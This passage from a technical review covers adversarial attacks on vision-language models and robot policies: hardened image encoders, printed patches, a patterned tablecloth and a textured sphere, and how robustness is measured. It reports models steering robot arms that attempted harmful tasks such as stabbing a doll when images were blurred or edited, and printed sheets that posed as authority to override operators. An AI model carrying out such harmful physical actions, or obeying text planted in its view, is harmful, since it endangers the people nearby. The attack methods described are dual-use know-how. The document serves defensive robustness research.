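So some robustness reaches a language model that took no part in the training. But FARE⁴ lost more than half of its score on both tasks at the budget it was trained for, so premise 1's claim that "embeddings barely move" overstates how stable this encoder is.

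Protection against targeted attacks was much better. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output one of six chosen sentences, including advice to sell stocks, using 25 images per sentence and 10,000 attack steps. The undefended model produced the attacker's sentence every time, but with FARE⁴ or TeCoA⁴ it never did at 4/255. Making an answer wrong probably takes a much smaller shift in the embedding than forcing a specific answer.

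Attacks prepared on a different model failed too. Images optimised against ordinary LLaVA reduced that model's caption score to 3.1, but LLaVA with FARE⁴ scored 105.3 on them, about the same as on unaltered images. Access to the public, undefended model therefore gives an attacker little help against a hardened one, at least when the changes are faint.

Other researchers have since reproduced the basic result. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* reports a FARE encoder retrained on COCO photographs instead of ImageNet. LLaVA with this encoder scored 45.2 CIDEr on captions and 33.0% on VQAv2 under attacks of size 4/255, close to the original figures. The paper also adds a loss term that keeps an attacked image close to its caption, which improved on FARE by about two CIDEr points and one percentage point of accuracy. The caption term alone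 did clearly worse than the FARE term alone.

### Combining the two methods, and finding where the robustness sits

TeCoA tends to be better on the categories it trained on and FARE on everything else. In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to get both advantages with a method called CARE. They train two copies of the CLIP encoder side by side, one with TeCoA's loss and one with FARE's. After every step, they move a third encoder's weights 0.1% of the way toward the average of the two copies' weights. Copies trained on different losses drift apart, and averaging them gives poor results, so each copy's loss has an extra term. This term trains the FARE copy to match the TeCoA copy's class scores on unaltered images, and the TeCoA copy to match the FARE copy's embeddings.

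In these results, classifier robustness and VLM robustness are only loosely connected. On ImageNet pictures attacked at 4/255, CARE reached 47.1%, against 44.3% for TeCoA and 33.3% for FARE. Inside LLaVA, CARE led FARE by only 2.3 points on question answering (23.0% against 20.7%), and the two tied on captions with an average of 31.9. Similarly, TeCoA had earlier beaten FARE by 11 points on attacked ImageNet pictures but given LLaVA worse captions.

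R-Adapt came from an experiment to find which parts of a hardened encoder make it robust. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the modules of ordinary CLIP one by one with those of a FARE encoder, attacking at 4/255 after each replacement. On one classification data set, replacing only the first layer, which turns image squares into embeddings, raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the first attention block raised it to 80.7%, and the many later layers added little. The hardened first layer dampens fine, rapidly varying detail, where much of the adversarial noise lies. The hardened attention block produces nearly the same output for any image. Its output for a blank white image had an average similarity of 0.95 to its output for 500 random images, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP.

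R-Adapt imitates these two effects and leaves all of CLIP's weights alone. It blurs the image slightly, then replaces the output h of the first attention block with

ĥ = αA + βh

where A is a fixed set of numbers called the anchor. In the simplest version A is the block's response to a white image, α is 1.2 and β is 0, so the block contributes a constant and the picture reaches the later layers only by the connection that bypasses it. A stronger version adjusts the anchor on 2,000 attacked images. Averaged over 16 data sets, it classified 67.0% of unaltered and 57.2% of attacked images correctly, against 56.2% and 52.8% for FARE.

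The R-Adapt experiments probably used much weaker attacks than usual, which casts doubt on their figures under attack. In these tests FARE lost only about three points between unaltered images and attacks at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues, using a similar collection of data sets, measured a fall from 61.1% to 32.4%, and the encoder retrained on COCO fell from 58.3% to 21.6%. The data sets differ somewhat, but not enough to explain a gap this large. The replacement experiment used the same kind of attack, so the early layers may matter less than it suggests. When Nie and colleagues put R-Adapt into LLaVA, they used a different attack, which tries to change the identity of a single object at 16/255. Correct captions rose from 21.3% without a defence to 85.3% with an anchor also trained at 16/255, but only to 38.7% with an anchor trained at 4/255.

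### Adversarial training from the start

Fine-tuning on ImageNet exposes an encoder to attacked versions of about 1.3 million images. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained a CLIP-type encoder adversarially from scratch on about a billion captioned images from the web. At each training step, an attack altered the images so that they seemed to match the wrong captions, and the encoder learned to pick the right ones. Training began with small images and two PGD steps and ended with larger images, four PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. It used about 5.8 billion samples, more than 2,000 times as many as FARE's two passes through ImageNet.

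LLaVA built on this encoder, ΔCLIP, scored 120.1 on unaltered COCO images, almost the same as with ordinary CLIP (121.7). At a perturbation budget of 4/255 it scored 100.1, against 52.8 with FARE⁴, and at 8/255 it scored 76.4 against 30.4. Part of that lead may come from differences other than the quantity of data, since ΔCLIP is a larger network than FARE's encoder, takes images at a higher resolution, and was trained in its last stage with twice FARE's budget.

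In a second stage, Wang and colleagues trained the rest of LLaVA adversarially. Training against attacks of size 8/255 raised VQAv2 accuracy under attacks of that size from 41.1% to 52.4%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 74.8% to 69.5%. The model broke down completely when they ran this stage with ordinary CLIP as the encoder.

### A test that predicts which encoders will carry over

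Training a VLM on every candidate encoder is slow, so Malik and colleagues devised a cheaper check. Take a robust encoder φ_r and the ordinary CLIP encoder φ_c. Keep both fixed and learn only a matrix W that translates the robust encoder's embeddings into CLIP's, by minimising the average over many images of

1 − cos( φ_c(x), W φ_r(x) )

The next step is to replace CLIP's image encoder with Wφ_r and attack the resulting model's zero-shot classification with ten PGD steps at 1/255. Because W is a matrix, it can rotate and rescale the features of φ_r but can't add information. If Wφ_r still classifies well under attack, φ_r must have kept the kind of meaning that CLIP's text embeddings describe, and a language model should be able to use it.

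Two encoders from the AdvXL family, trained adversarially on captioned web images and then on ImageNet, did well, while several classifiers trained adversarially on ImageNet alone did poorly. Malik and colleagues then put encoders of both kinds into LLaVA using its standard training, which adapts the projector and the language model to the encoder. They attacked the resulting models with the full APGD ensemble at 8/255. The table shows averages over two captioning and four question-answering data sets.

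| Encoder in LLaVA | Adversarial training data | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16 classifier | ImageNet with labels | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| FARE⁴ | ImageNet without labels | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL-G | Web images with captions, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
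| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web images with captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

The check sorted these encoders correctly, but the task was fairly easy because only three of the encoders it had scored were then used in LLaVA, and they fell into two widely separated groups. It is not yet clear whether the check can rank encoders of similar quality.

Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on images together with text is the critical factor, and that scale with images alone is not enough. The last two rows support this best. AdvXL-G is much larger than AdvXLCLIP-L and had extra adversarial training on ImageNet, yet it was worse in every column. Finishing with training on ImageNet's labelled photographs seems to have destroyed some of what a VLM needs. AdvXLCLIP-L has the same architecture as FARE's encoder, so its advantage over FARE doesn't come from size.

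The claim about scale is harder to establish from this table. The image-only classifier is small and saw only ImageNet, while the encoders trained with text saw web-scale data. An encoder trained adversarially on a billion images without captions would separate the effects of scale and text, but the comparison doesn't include one. The results show that large-scale adversarial training with text works and small-scale training on labels doesn't, but it remains unclear how much of the difference is due to the text.

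### Training the whole model

None of the set-ups in that table trained the language model on attacked images, so Malik and colleagues repeated the last stage of LLaVA's training with attacks added. For each picture, question and correct answer, they used three PGD steps within 4/255 to search for the change that makes the correct answer least likely, then trained the projector and language model to give that answer anyway. The encoder stayed frozen.

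With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, accuracy on attacked questions at 8/255 rose from 25.9% to 30.2%, even though the training budget was half the test budget. Caption scores under attack rose from 41.6 to 43.5. The caption gain is small enough to need some caution, since changing the number of PGD steps from three to one or five lowered a similar score by about a point. On unaltered images, caption scores fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and question accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4%.

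The same procedure failed with ordinary CLIP. The caption score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, question-answering accuracy fell from 54.6% to 36.5%, and robustness to the ensemble was still zero. Wang and colleagues saw a similar collapse. The likely reason is that an attack on ordinary CLIP leaves so little information about the image in the embedding that the language model can only learn to answer without it. With the robust encoder, the embeddings of attacked and unaltered images had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, compared with 0.53 for ordinary CLIP, so the language model still had information about the image to use.

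When Malik and colleagues also let the encoder change during this stage, the caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, even though the training included attacks. Wang and colleagues also let their encoder change, but at a twentieth of the normal learning rate, and the model still gained robustness. An encoder may keep its protection only if it is adjusted slowly, which matters for premise 3 because OpenVLA's developers adjusted theirs.

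### The price, and attacks beyond the training budget

All the hardened encoders reduce performance on ordinary images, by amounts that vary with the task and the encoder. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, FARE⁴ lowered LLaVA's caption score by 11%, but its accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about text in images, fell by a quarter, from 37.1% to 27.6%. In Malik and colleagues' tests, TextVQA accuracy was 42.9% with ordinary CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L, 31.0% with FARE⁴ and 9.8% with the ImageNet classifier. A first layer that dampens fine detail would explain this pattern, because reading small print depends on that detail. FARE⁴ also made LLaVA more likely to report objects that weren't there. On POPE, a benchmark for this error, the score fell from 86.4 to 77.1 with FARE⁴, but only to 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L.

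Protection can fade quickly once attacks exceed the training budget, though some remains. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, FARE², trained at 2/255, averaged 70.6% on unaltered images, 44.6% at 2/255 and 18.6% at 4/255. TeCoA² declined more slowly, to 32.2% at 4/255. Scores also depend on the strength of the attack method, as with undefended LLaVA. At 8/255, Malik and colleagues measured a COCO caption score of 48.6 for FARE⁴ with a single APGD run and 17.9 with the ensemble.

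Resistance to targeted attacks also weakens as perturbations grow. Wang and colleagues could not make LLaVA with FARE⁴ produce a chosen sentence at 4/255, but at 16/255 they succeeded in 65% of attempts. With TeCoA⁴ they succeeded in 27% at the same size, and they attribute the lower rate partly to that model's tendency to describe things unrelated to the image. At 8/255, Wang and colleagues succeeded in under 2% of attempts with 5,000 attack steps, whereas Malik and colleagues report that most attacks succeeded with 10,000. The longer attack is probably the better guide to robustness, because Schlarmann and colleagues had already found that targeted attacks need many steps to work.

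Premise 1 is therefore partly true for the best encoders. Faint changes of up to about 4/255 move their embeddings only a little, and larger changes do more damage as they grow. Premise 2 is true under some conditions. Robustness that a classifier learned from ImageNet labels mostly does not carry over to the VLM. Robustness does carry over when the encoder learned it from a broad range of images with text, and the rest of the VLM either trained on that encoder or receives embeddings close to those it trained on. Even then, the best LLaVA in Malik and colleagues' main comparison answered 30% of questions correctly under the strongest attack, compared with 49% without an attack. All of these encoders trained only against faint changes spread over the whole image, not against printed patches.

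## How image attacks on robot policies work and what they achieve

FARE, TeCoA and the other hardened encoders were trained to withstand faint changes spread over a whole image. Attackers can use other methods, and most researchers who attack robot policies now do. Their results bear on premise 4 of the transfer argument, that an encoder's robustness covers whatever a robot's cameras can capture.

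### What an attacker can change in a robot's world

An attacker who has broken into the robot's software can alter every pixel of every frame in the camera feed, as faintly or drastically as they like. Without that access, the attacker has to change something in the camera's view.

The easiest thing to add to a robot's surroundings is a printed patch, lying on the table or standing at its edge. The printer, the lighting and the viewing angle limit how accurately the camera captures the pattern. Many arms also carry a second camera on the wrist, which films the patch from changing angles and distances as the arm moves. Flat patches work against fixed cameras but weaken when the camera moves, so *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) puts the pattern on a three-dimensional object instead. Other researchers have tried a textured ball and a tablecloth.

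Printed words can work too, without an optimised pattern. CLIP learned to match pictures with text, so a word in a picture can override what the object looks like. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) put stickers with printed words in a simulated household where a robot relied on CLIP to find objects, and misled it in 67.8% of 59 episodes. An attacker can also change the lighting, for instance with a spotlight, or interfere with the sensors. *Phantom Menace* (2025) simulated physical attacks on sensors, found several VLAs vulnerable, and confirmed the effect on real robots.

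Some tests on real robots use digital patches. In *PASA-KV* (2026), a real arm moved real objects, but the researchers drew the patch digitally over the head camera's picture and left the wrist camera's picture unchanged, so glare, distance and viewing angle never affected the patch. Such a test shows that a real robot can't recover from a corrupted picture, but a printed patch might not corrupt the picture in the same way.

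### Why attacks on robots moved from noise to patches

Faint noise is impractical without access to the recorded pixels, as Xu and colleagues noted, and it may not be the natural choice for attacking a robot even with that access. In still-image research, the budget ε limits the changes to a photograph so that a person looking at it should notice nothing odd. Usually nobody watches a robot's camera feed frame by frame, so an intruder who controls the feed has little reason to be subtle. People in the room with the robot might notice something, but they could easily mistake a patterned sticker for a shipping label.

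Some researchers still study faint image noise as an attack on robots. *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations* (Pan et al., 2026) applies it to policies that generate actions by flow matching. The encoder defences were trained almost entirely on noise, which is a very different kind of change from a patch.

A patch can change a picture far more than the small noise used to train robust encoders. *ExecGap* (Tang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) attacks robot policies with a patch of 50 by 50 pixels on a picture of 224 by 224, which covers 7,500 of the picture's 150,528 brightness values. If the patch moves each of those values by half the brightness range on average, the distance between the clean and altered pictures, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is about 11,000 brightness levels. Noise that moves every value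 in the picture by 4 levels, the most a 4/255 budget allows, produces a distance of about 1,550. An encoder trained at 4/255 was therefore not trained on anything like the patched picture. It may still cope somewhat better than an ordinary encoder, for example because it relies less on fine detail, but its training doesn't guarantee that.

### Pushing the arm off course

Wang, Han and colleagues carried out the first systematic attacks on a VLA in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2025). In outline, they looked for

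the patch δ that maximises E[ ‖ f(o_t ⊕ δ, ℓ) − a_t ‖ ]

Here f is the policy, o_t is a recorded camera image, ℓ is the instruction and a_t is the correct action for that image. E is the average over many recorded images, so one patch has to work throughout an episode. The attack uses gradients to find the patch, much as PGD does.

OpenVLA suits this objective well because action bins that are further apart represent movements that differ more. One version of the attack pushes the tokens as far as possible from the correct ones. Another targets only the three numbers for position, so that the gripper moves in the wrong direction. A third pulls the policy towards a wrong action that the attacker has chosen. Xu and colleagues point out that the first two require access to all of the policy's weights and some knowledge of either its token scheme or the arm it controls.

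Tang and colleagues reran the three attacks on LIBERO, with 500 episodes per suite for each policy and attack. The table gives average success over the four suites. The last column shows their own attack, ExecGap.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Attacks of Wang, Han and colleagues | ExecGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 63% | not tested | about 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 91% | 65–67% | 67% |
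| π0 | 92% | 87% | 62–64% | 62% |

OpenVLA has no resistance, while π0 and OpenVLA's successor, OpenVLA-OFT, still complete about two thirds of their tasks. Part of that difference probably comes from the attack rather than the policies. Wang, Han and colleagues designed their objectives around OpenVLA's tokens, which the other two policies don't use. For π0, Tang and colleagues also computed gradients at only three fixed points in the process that generates an action, rather than through the whole process.

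ExecGap starts from the observation that a policy's output is only a command, which the controller and motors then have to carry out. An arm stretched almost straight can turn its joints a long way and hardly move the gripper outwards. In some directions, the motors are too weak to accelerate the arm much. ExecGap aims to enlarge the gap

‖ u_t − e_t ‖

between the commanded movement u_t and the movement e_t that the arm actually makes. Tang and colleagues could not compute gradients through a physical arm, so for each recorded position they worked out the directions in which the arm moves worst, and then optimised the patch to push commands that way.

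With OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial suite, the patch increased the angle between commanded and actual movement from 11.5° to 28.8°, compared with 24° to 26° under the older attacks. But tasks failed no more often than under those attacks. In a separate test, Tang and colleagues sent the arm commands of equal size from 400 positions. The arm's movement deviated from the command by an average of 24° for commands in the weak directions, 16° for random commands and 22° for commands that reversed the demonstrated movement. Much of the damage may therefore come from sending the arm the wrong way, whether or not it has difficulty moving in that direction.

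In both kinds of attack, the attacker can study recordings of whole episodes beforehand. By contrast, in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, the attacker has only the first frames of an episode and must then fix one patch for the rest of it. The method places the patch where the model's attention concentrates as it processes the instruction. It then optimises the pattern both to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to make the arm's path bend sharply.

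Using 30 frames, this attack made OpenVLA fail 81% of LIBERO episodes on average. The attacks of Wang, Han and colleagues, which reduce OpenVLA's success rate to zero when they have complete demonstrations, caused only 55% to 59% failure with the same 30 frames. All these rates include episodes that OpenVLA would have failed anyway. Under one of the older patches, the arm typically strayed briefly and then recovered. The new attack was less effective than average on the Spatial suite (74% failure), where the movements are short and tightly constrained, so the policy could correct small deviations before the episode ended.

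### Attacking the encoder instead of the actions

An attacker who knows nothing about a robot's action format can go for the stage before it. Xu and colleagues call their method the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA). It needs the weights of the encoders, which turn the picture and the instruction into embeddings, but not those of the language model that produces the action. It searches for

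the patch δ that maximises E[ α · L_patch + (1 − α) · L_align ]

where α sets the balance between two measures of damage. L_patch compares each image square's embedding before and after the attack. It is large when a square's altered embedding resembles its own original no better than the altered embeddings of other squares do, which means that the encoder has lost track of what is where. The other measure is

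L_align = average over i and j of | cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(pᵢ′, wⱼ) |

Here pᵢ and pᵢ′ are the embeddings of the i-th image square without and with the patch, and wⱼ is the embedding of the j-th word of the instruction. If a square showing a bowl has a similarity of 0.30 to the word "bowl", and the patch lowers this to 0.10, the pair adds 0.20 to the sum. Xu and colleagues keep both measures because some VLAs link pictures to words only loosely, so disturbing that link would do them little harm.

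EDPA closely resembles the attack on a VLM's encoder that maximises ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖², but it uses a patch instead of noise. It targets the same component that FARE hardens, so an encoder defence could stop it. However, it is unclear whether training against noise also protects the encoder against patches. Xu and colleagues trained OpenVLA's encoder directly on EDPA patches instead of relying on noise training.

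### One pattern for several policies

Transfer matters more for robots than for chatbots in one respect, because an attacker who leaves a sticker in a workshop may not know which policy the robot there runs. Lu, Yu and colleagues, in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), therefore designed a single patch meant to work on many tasks and on policies whose internals the attacker hasn't inspected. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RefCloth*, pursued the same goal with a tablecloth, which lies under the objects and stays in view of both cameras while the arm moves.

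RefCloth needs the weights of one policy, OpenVLA-OFT. It looks for a cloth pattern θ that maximises

(1/m) · ‖ z_θ − z_0 ‖²

where z_θ is the list of m numbers that the policy's last layer produces with the patterned cloth in view, and z_0 is the same list with a plain cloth. The objective sets no wrong action as a target. It only drives the internal numbers away from their normal values. During the search, Liu and colleagues rotated, mirrored and shifted the pattern at random, for the same reason that makers of patches average over viewpoints. This made a large difference. On π0.5, a newer policy from the makers of π0, average success was 80.5% with a pattern optimised without these variations and 49% with them.

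Liu and colleagues then tested the finished pattern on π0 and π0.5, neither of which was used to make it. They also tested EDPA and the patch of Lu, Yu and colleagues, each as an ordinary patch and with its objective adapted to the cloth. The table shows success in simulation across the four LIBERO suites.

| What the cameras had in view | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 89.8% | 94.0% |
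| Random patches | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Patch of Lu, Yu and colleagues | 63.3% | 83.5% |
| EDPA patches | 49.3% | 68.3% |
| Plain cloth | 75.8% | 92.8% |
| Cloths with random patterns | 56.0% | 86.4% |
| Cloth, objective of Lu, Yu and colleagues | 25.3% | 64.3% |
| Cloth, EDPA objective | 14.3% | 57.0% |
| RefCloth | 13.3% | 49.0% |

The controls are the most useful part of this experiment. A cloth with a random pattern, matched to RefCloth in how strongly it departs from the plain colour, lowered π0's score by about 34 points. A policy trained on a limited set of scenes can fail simply because a scene looks unfamiliar. The optimised pattern lowered the score by another 43 points, and only this further drop can be attributed to the attack. Against π0.5, the patch of Lu, Yu and colleagues did hardly better than random patches, though that result comes from a competing team that reran the method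 in its own set-up.

The surface the attack was applied to also mattered more than the attack's objective, at least for π0. With EDPA, π0's success rate was 49% when the attack was applied as a set of patches and 14% when it was applied as a cloth, almost as low as with RefCloth. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels fills about 4% of a 256 by 256 frame, while the cloth typically filled 12% to 24% of the main camera's image and 23% to 41% of the wrist camera's.

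To separate the effects of the pattern in each camera, Liu and colleagues rendered it in only one view at a time, with a plain cloth in the other. π0.5 completed 98 of 100 Object episodes with the plain cloth in both views, 88 with the pattern in the main view only, 75 with it in the wrist view only, and 34 with it in both. In 38 episodes the policy succeeded with the pattern in either view alone but failed with it in both. A clean view from one camera can apparently make up for a corrupted view from the other, but a patterned cloth in the scene appears in both. The arm still moved purposefully in some of the failures. For example, with the patterned cloth in view, it picked up a milk carton and put it in the basket instead of the ketchup.

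RefCloth has so far worked only in simulation, where fabric doesn't crease and the lighting doesn't change. Its pattern can change each brightness value by up to 64/255, eight times the standard limit for noise attacks. The attacker also has to place a 60 by 40 centimetre cloth under the objects the robot is handling.

### Printed patches and textured objects on real robots

Tang and colleagues printed their patch and laid it on the tabletop in view of the camera, without adjusting the pattern to the real scene. They tested OpenVLA on two different arms and π0 on one of them. The partial-observation researchers used OpenVLA on an arm of the same make, a ROKAE, but mounted an 18-centimetre patch on a rigid support facing the camera. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) used an existing patch attack on a small arm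 that had to put a yellow duck into a blue bowl.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, attacked robot policies with a textured sphere three centimetres in radius, without access to the policies' weights. They tried slightly different textures on the sphere in simulation, compared how badly the robot failed with each, and adjusted the texture in the direction that made the failures worse. This took about a week on one processor. They then printed the sphere and put it in front of a real two-armed robot.

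| Attack | Robot task and policy | Attempts per condition | Success without attack | Success with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExecGap patch | Kinova arm, OpenVLA | 50 | 64% | 28% |
| ExecGap patch | ROKAE arm, OpenVLA | 50 | 74% | 36% |
| ExecGap patch | ROKAE arm, π0 | 50 | 86% | 48% |
| Partial-observation patch | Bottle into pot, OpenVLA | 50 | 72% | 12% |
| Partial-observation patch | Toy tiger between bowls, OpenVLA | 50 | 58% | 8% |
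| Existing patch attack | Duck into bowl, OpenVLA | 20 | 95% | 25% |
| Textured sphere | Five tasks, RDT-1B | not reported | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| Textured sphere | Five tasks, π0 | not reported | 60.2% | 28.4% |

Trials on real robots are slow, and 50 per condition leave wide margins of error. The 36-point drop for the Kinova arm has a 95% margin of roughly 18 points either way. The results are enough to conclude that the patch does harm, but not that one of these attacks is stronger than another. The partial-observation patch may have had a larger effect partly because it was mounted facing the camera squarely.

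A greater weakness is that Tang and colleagues, the partial-observation researchers and Yang and colleagues all compared an attacked scene only with an untouched one, never with one containing a harmless object of the same size. In simulation, random patches lowered π0's score by about 5 points in Tang and colleagues' tests and 17 in Liu and colleagues'. An effect of that size could not explain a fall from 72% to 12%, but it could explain a good part of the smaller drops.

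The results for the sphere need the most caution. Yang and colleagues did not test a plain sphere in simulation either. In simulated scenes with changing lights and clutter, success fell to about 2%, but it was only about 35% without the sphere. On the real robot, the loss of success was between 79% and 84% of the loss in simulation for all ten combinations of policy and task. That range is remarkably narrow for real-robot trials, and it is hard to judge without the number of attempts. In simulation, a sphere visible only to the wrist cameras lowered success by 16 to 21 points, compared with 12 to 15 points for one visible only to the overhead camera, which agrees with RefCloth.

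Even with these reservations, the attacks on OpenVLA were tested in separate experiments on several arms, and the two most thorough sets of trials both showed large losses. Once a patch exists, using it doesn't require access to the robot's computer. But ExecGap needed the policy's full weights and a model of the arm, and the partial-observation method needed the policy's attention maps.

### General-purpose models that steer arms directly

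Some robots use a general-purpose VLM instead of a VLA. The VLM takes in camera images and sets arm positions through tool calls. Such a model can refuse an instruction, so attackers can also use altered images to hide from it that a task is dangerous.

Robocurve, an American company that tests robots, published RoboSpoof, a study of this kind, in November 2026. Arab48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026), an Arabic news report, describes the set-up. Two models from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google, all at their highest reasoning setting, each controlled two robot arms using three low-resolution cameras. The five tasks included stabbing a baby doll with a knife, pouring water into a toaster and mixing two hazardous chemicals. The researchers gave the models the original pictures, pictures blurred to imitate an unclear lens, or pictures edited with AI to hide the danger, with the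 doll replaced by an apple and the toaster by a cooking pot. Each model attempted each task 12 times per condition, for a total of 900 trials.

The models attempted the dangerous task, successfully or not, in 81 of 300 trials with clear pictures (27%), 263 with blurred ones (88%) and 291 with edited ones (97%), according to ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026), a Japanese news report.

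The 97% is the less surprising figure. Robocurve's instruction was to stab the object on the table, and a person who saw only the edited feed would also have seen an apple, so the edited picture isn't an adversarial example by the usual definition. The result for blur is more worrying. Blur requires no optimisation or knowledge of the model, and a dirty lens might be enough to cause it. The models mostly went ahead when they could have asked for a clearer view or declined.

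The low rate for clear pictures may not be typical. In September, Robocurve had run a similar test without altering any images. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted 158 of 160 harmful tasks that didn't involve the doll, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. With the doll, Fable refused all 20 times and Astra never did. The tasks and some of the models differed between the two studies, and Arab48 suggests that the models in RoboSpoof had instructions against harmful tasks. How much danger an altered picture adds therefore depends heavily on how often the model would refuse without it.

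Attackers can also target such models with written text. Four researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design put printed sheets in front of a robot arm's camera and ran 5,670 trials with models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, as Arab48 also reports. Some sheets were ordinary signs, while others redefined the task, posed as messages from someone in authority or contradicted the operator's orders. Some models were easier to mislead than others, and some of the sheets that claimed authority or contradicted the operator had high success rates.

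A hardened encoder would offer little protection against either attack. FARE protects only against changes of a few brightness levels. Even an encoder that worked perfectly would embed the edited doll as an apple and pass the sentence on the printed sheet to the language model intact.

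## Telling real robustness from a weak attack

π0 withstood patch attacks far better than OpenVLA did, but perhaps only because the attacks suited OpenVLA. A success rate alone can't show whether a policy is robust or the attack was weak, and the whole transfer argument rests on figures of this kind.

### Three quantities with one name

Researchers use the word "robustness" for three different quantities. Let S(δ) be a policy's task success rate when its inputs undergo a change δ.

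- Tolerance of ordinary disturbances is the average of S over changes that nobody chose with the policy in mind, such as dim light, a nudged camera or sensor noise.
- Resistance to a fixed attack is S(δ₀), where δ₀ is the change that one particular procedure produced.
- Worst-case robustness is the lowest value of S(δ) over every change within a stated limit, such as 8/255 or a patch of a given size.

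Testing a policy with one attack gives only an upper bound on its worst-case success rate. If a policy succeeds 84% of the time under one attack and 18% under another, its worst-case success rate is at most 18%, and a better attack might lower it further. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while the defence's designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

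### Ordinary disturbances

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten open policies under seven kinds of disturbance. For example, they moved the main camera up to twice as far away, turned it by a few degrees, or started the arm with its joints at unusual angles. The table shows success rates for four of the policies. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that generates actions as tokens.

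| Disturbance | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% | 66.4% |
| Arm's starting position | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.8% |
| Reworded instruction | 26.8% | 81.5% | 61.0% | 63.3% |
| Object layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.8% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% | 73.0% |
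| Background textures | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% | 67.7% |

Changes in camera viewpoint and starting position hurt performance most. Trinh and colleagues later ran OpenVLA-OFT on a sample of the same tasks and measured 57.5% and 37.5% for these two changes, close to the original figures. A hardened encoder would probably help little here, because moving the arm or camera changes the scene, so the embedding should change too.

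Some of the apparent tolerance comes from policies ignoring part of their input. OpenVLA-OFT coped well with reworded instructions, so Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, and the policy's success rate on the Object suite hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero because it usually still fetched the original one. The policies also coped much better with extra objects on the table than with a target in a new place, which suggests they had partly memorised where objects were.

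Pairs of disturbances lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by more than their separate effects would predict. Training one version of OpenVLA-OFT further on 20,000 varied demonstrations raised its success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera changed, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when starting positions changed.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, ran a similar comparison with 17 disturbances, concluded that π0 was the most robust of three policies, and based their own training method on it. Averaged over the disturbances, π0 succeeded 62.6% of the time and OpenVLA 34.4%, with π0-FAST about five points behind π0. Much of the gap between π0 and OpenVLA is present even without disturbances. π0 completes 96.0% of undisturbed tasks. If OpenVLA completes about 76.5%, as in Fei and colleagues' table, the disturbances lower π0's success rate by some 33 points and OpenVLA's by some 42.

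π0's lead over π0-FAST didn't hold up in Fei and colleagues' tests. Over their full benchmark of 10,030 tasks, π0-FAST averaged 61.6% and π0 only 53.6%. The two lists of disturbances explain at least part of the reversal. Five of Guo and colleagues' 17 disturbances corrupt the robot's movements, which Fei and colleagues left alone. Guo and colleagues imitated camera errors by shifting or rotating the flat picture, and they never changed the arm's starting position, which is where π0 did worst. An average over disturbances ranks policies only for the disturbances on the list.

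### How a useless gradient makes a model look robust

Most attacks follow the gradient, so they fail when the gradient gives no useful direction, even if a harmful image exists. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the model receives the image. Values of 99, 100 and 101 all become 96. Since tiny changes to the input don't change the output, the computed gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to find an attack. But an attacker with a budget of 8 levels can still raise a value from 100 to 108, which rounds to 112, so the model receives a change of 16 levels, twice the budget.

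Athalye and colleagues solve this by keeping the rounding when they compute the model's output and ignoring it when they compute the gradient. The rounded image is close to the original, so the gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. They describe two other causes of useless gradients. Some defences add randomness, so each gradient reflects one random draw, and the attacker averages over many draws, as makers of patches average over viewpoints. Others run a network repeatedly on its own output, which can make the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker then rewrites the problem so that the gradient no longer passes through the loop.

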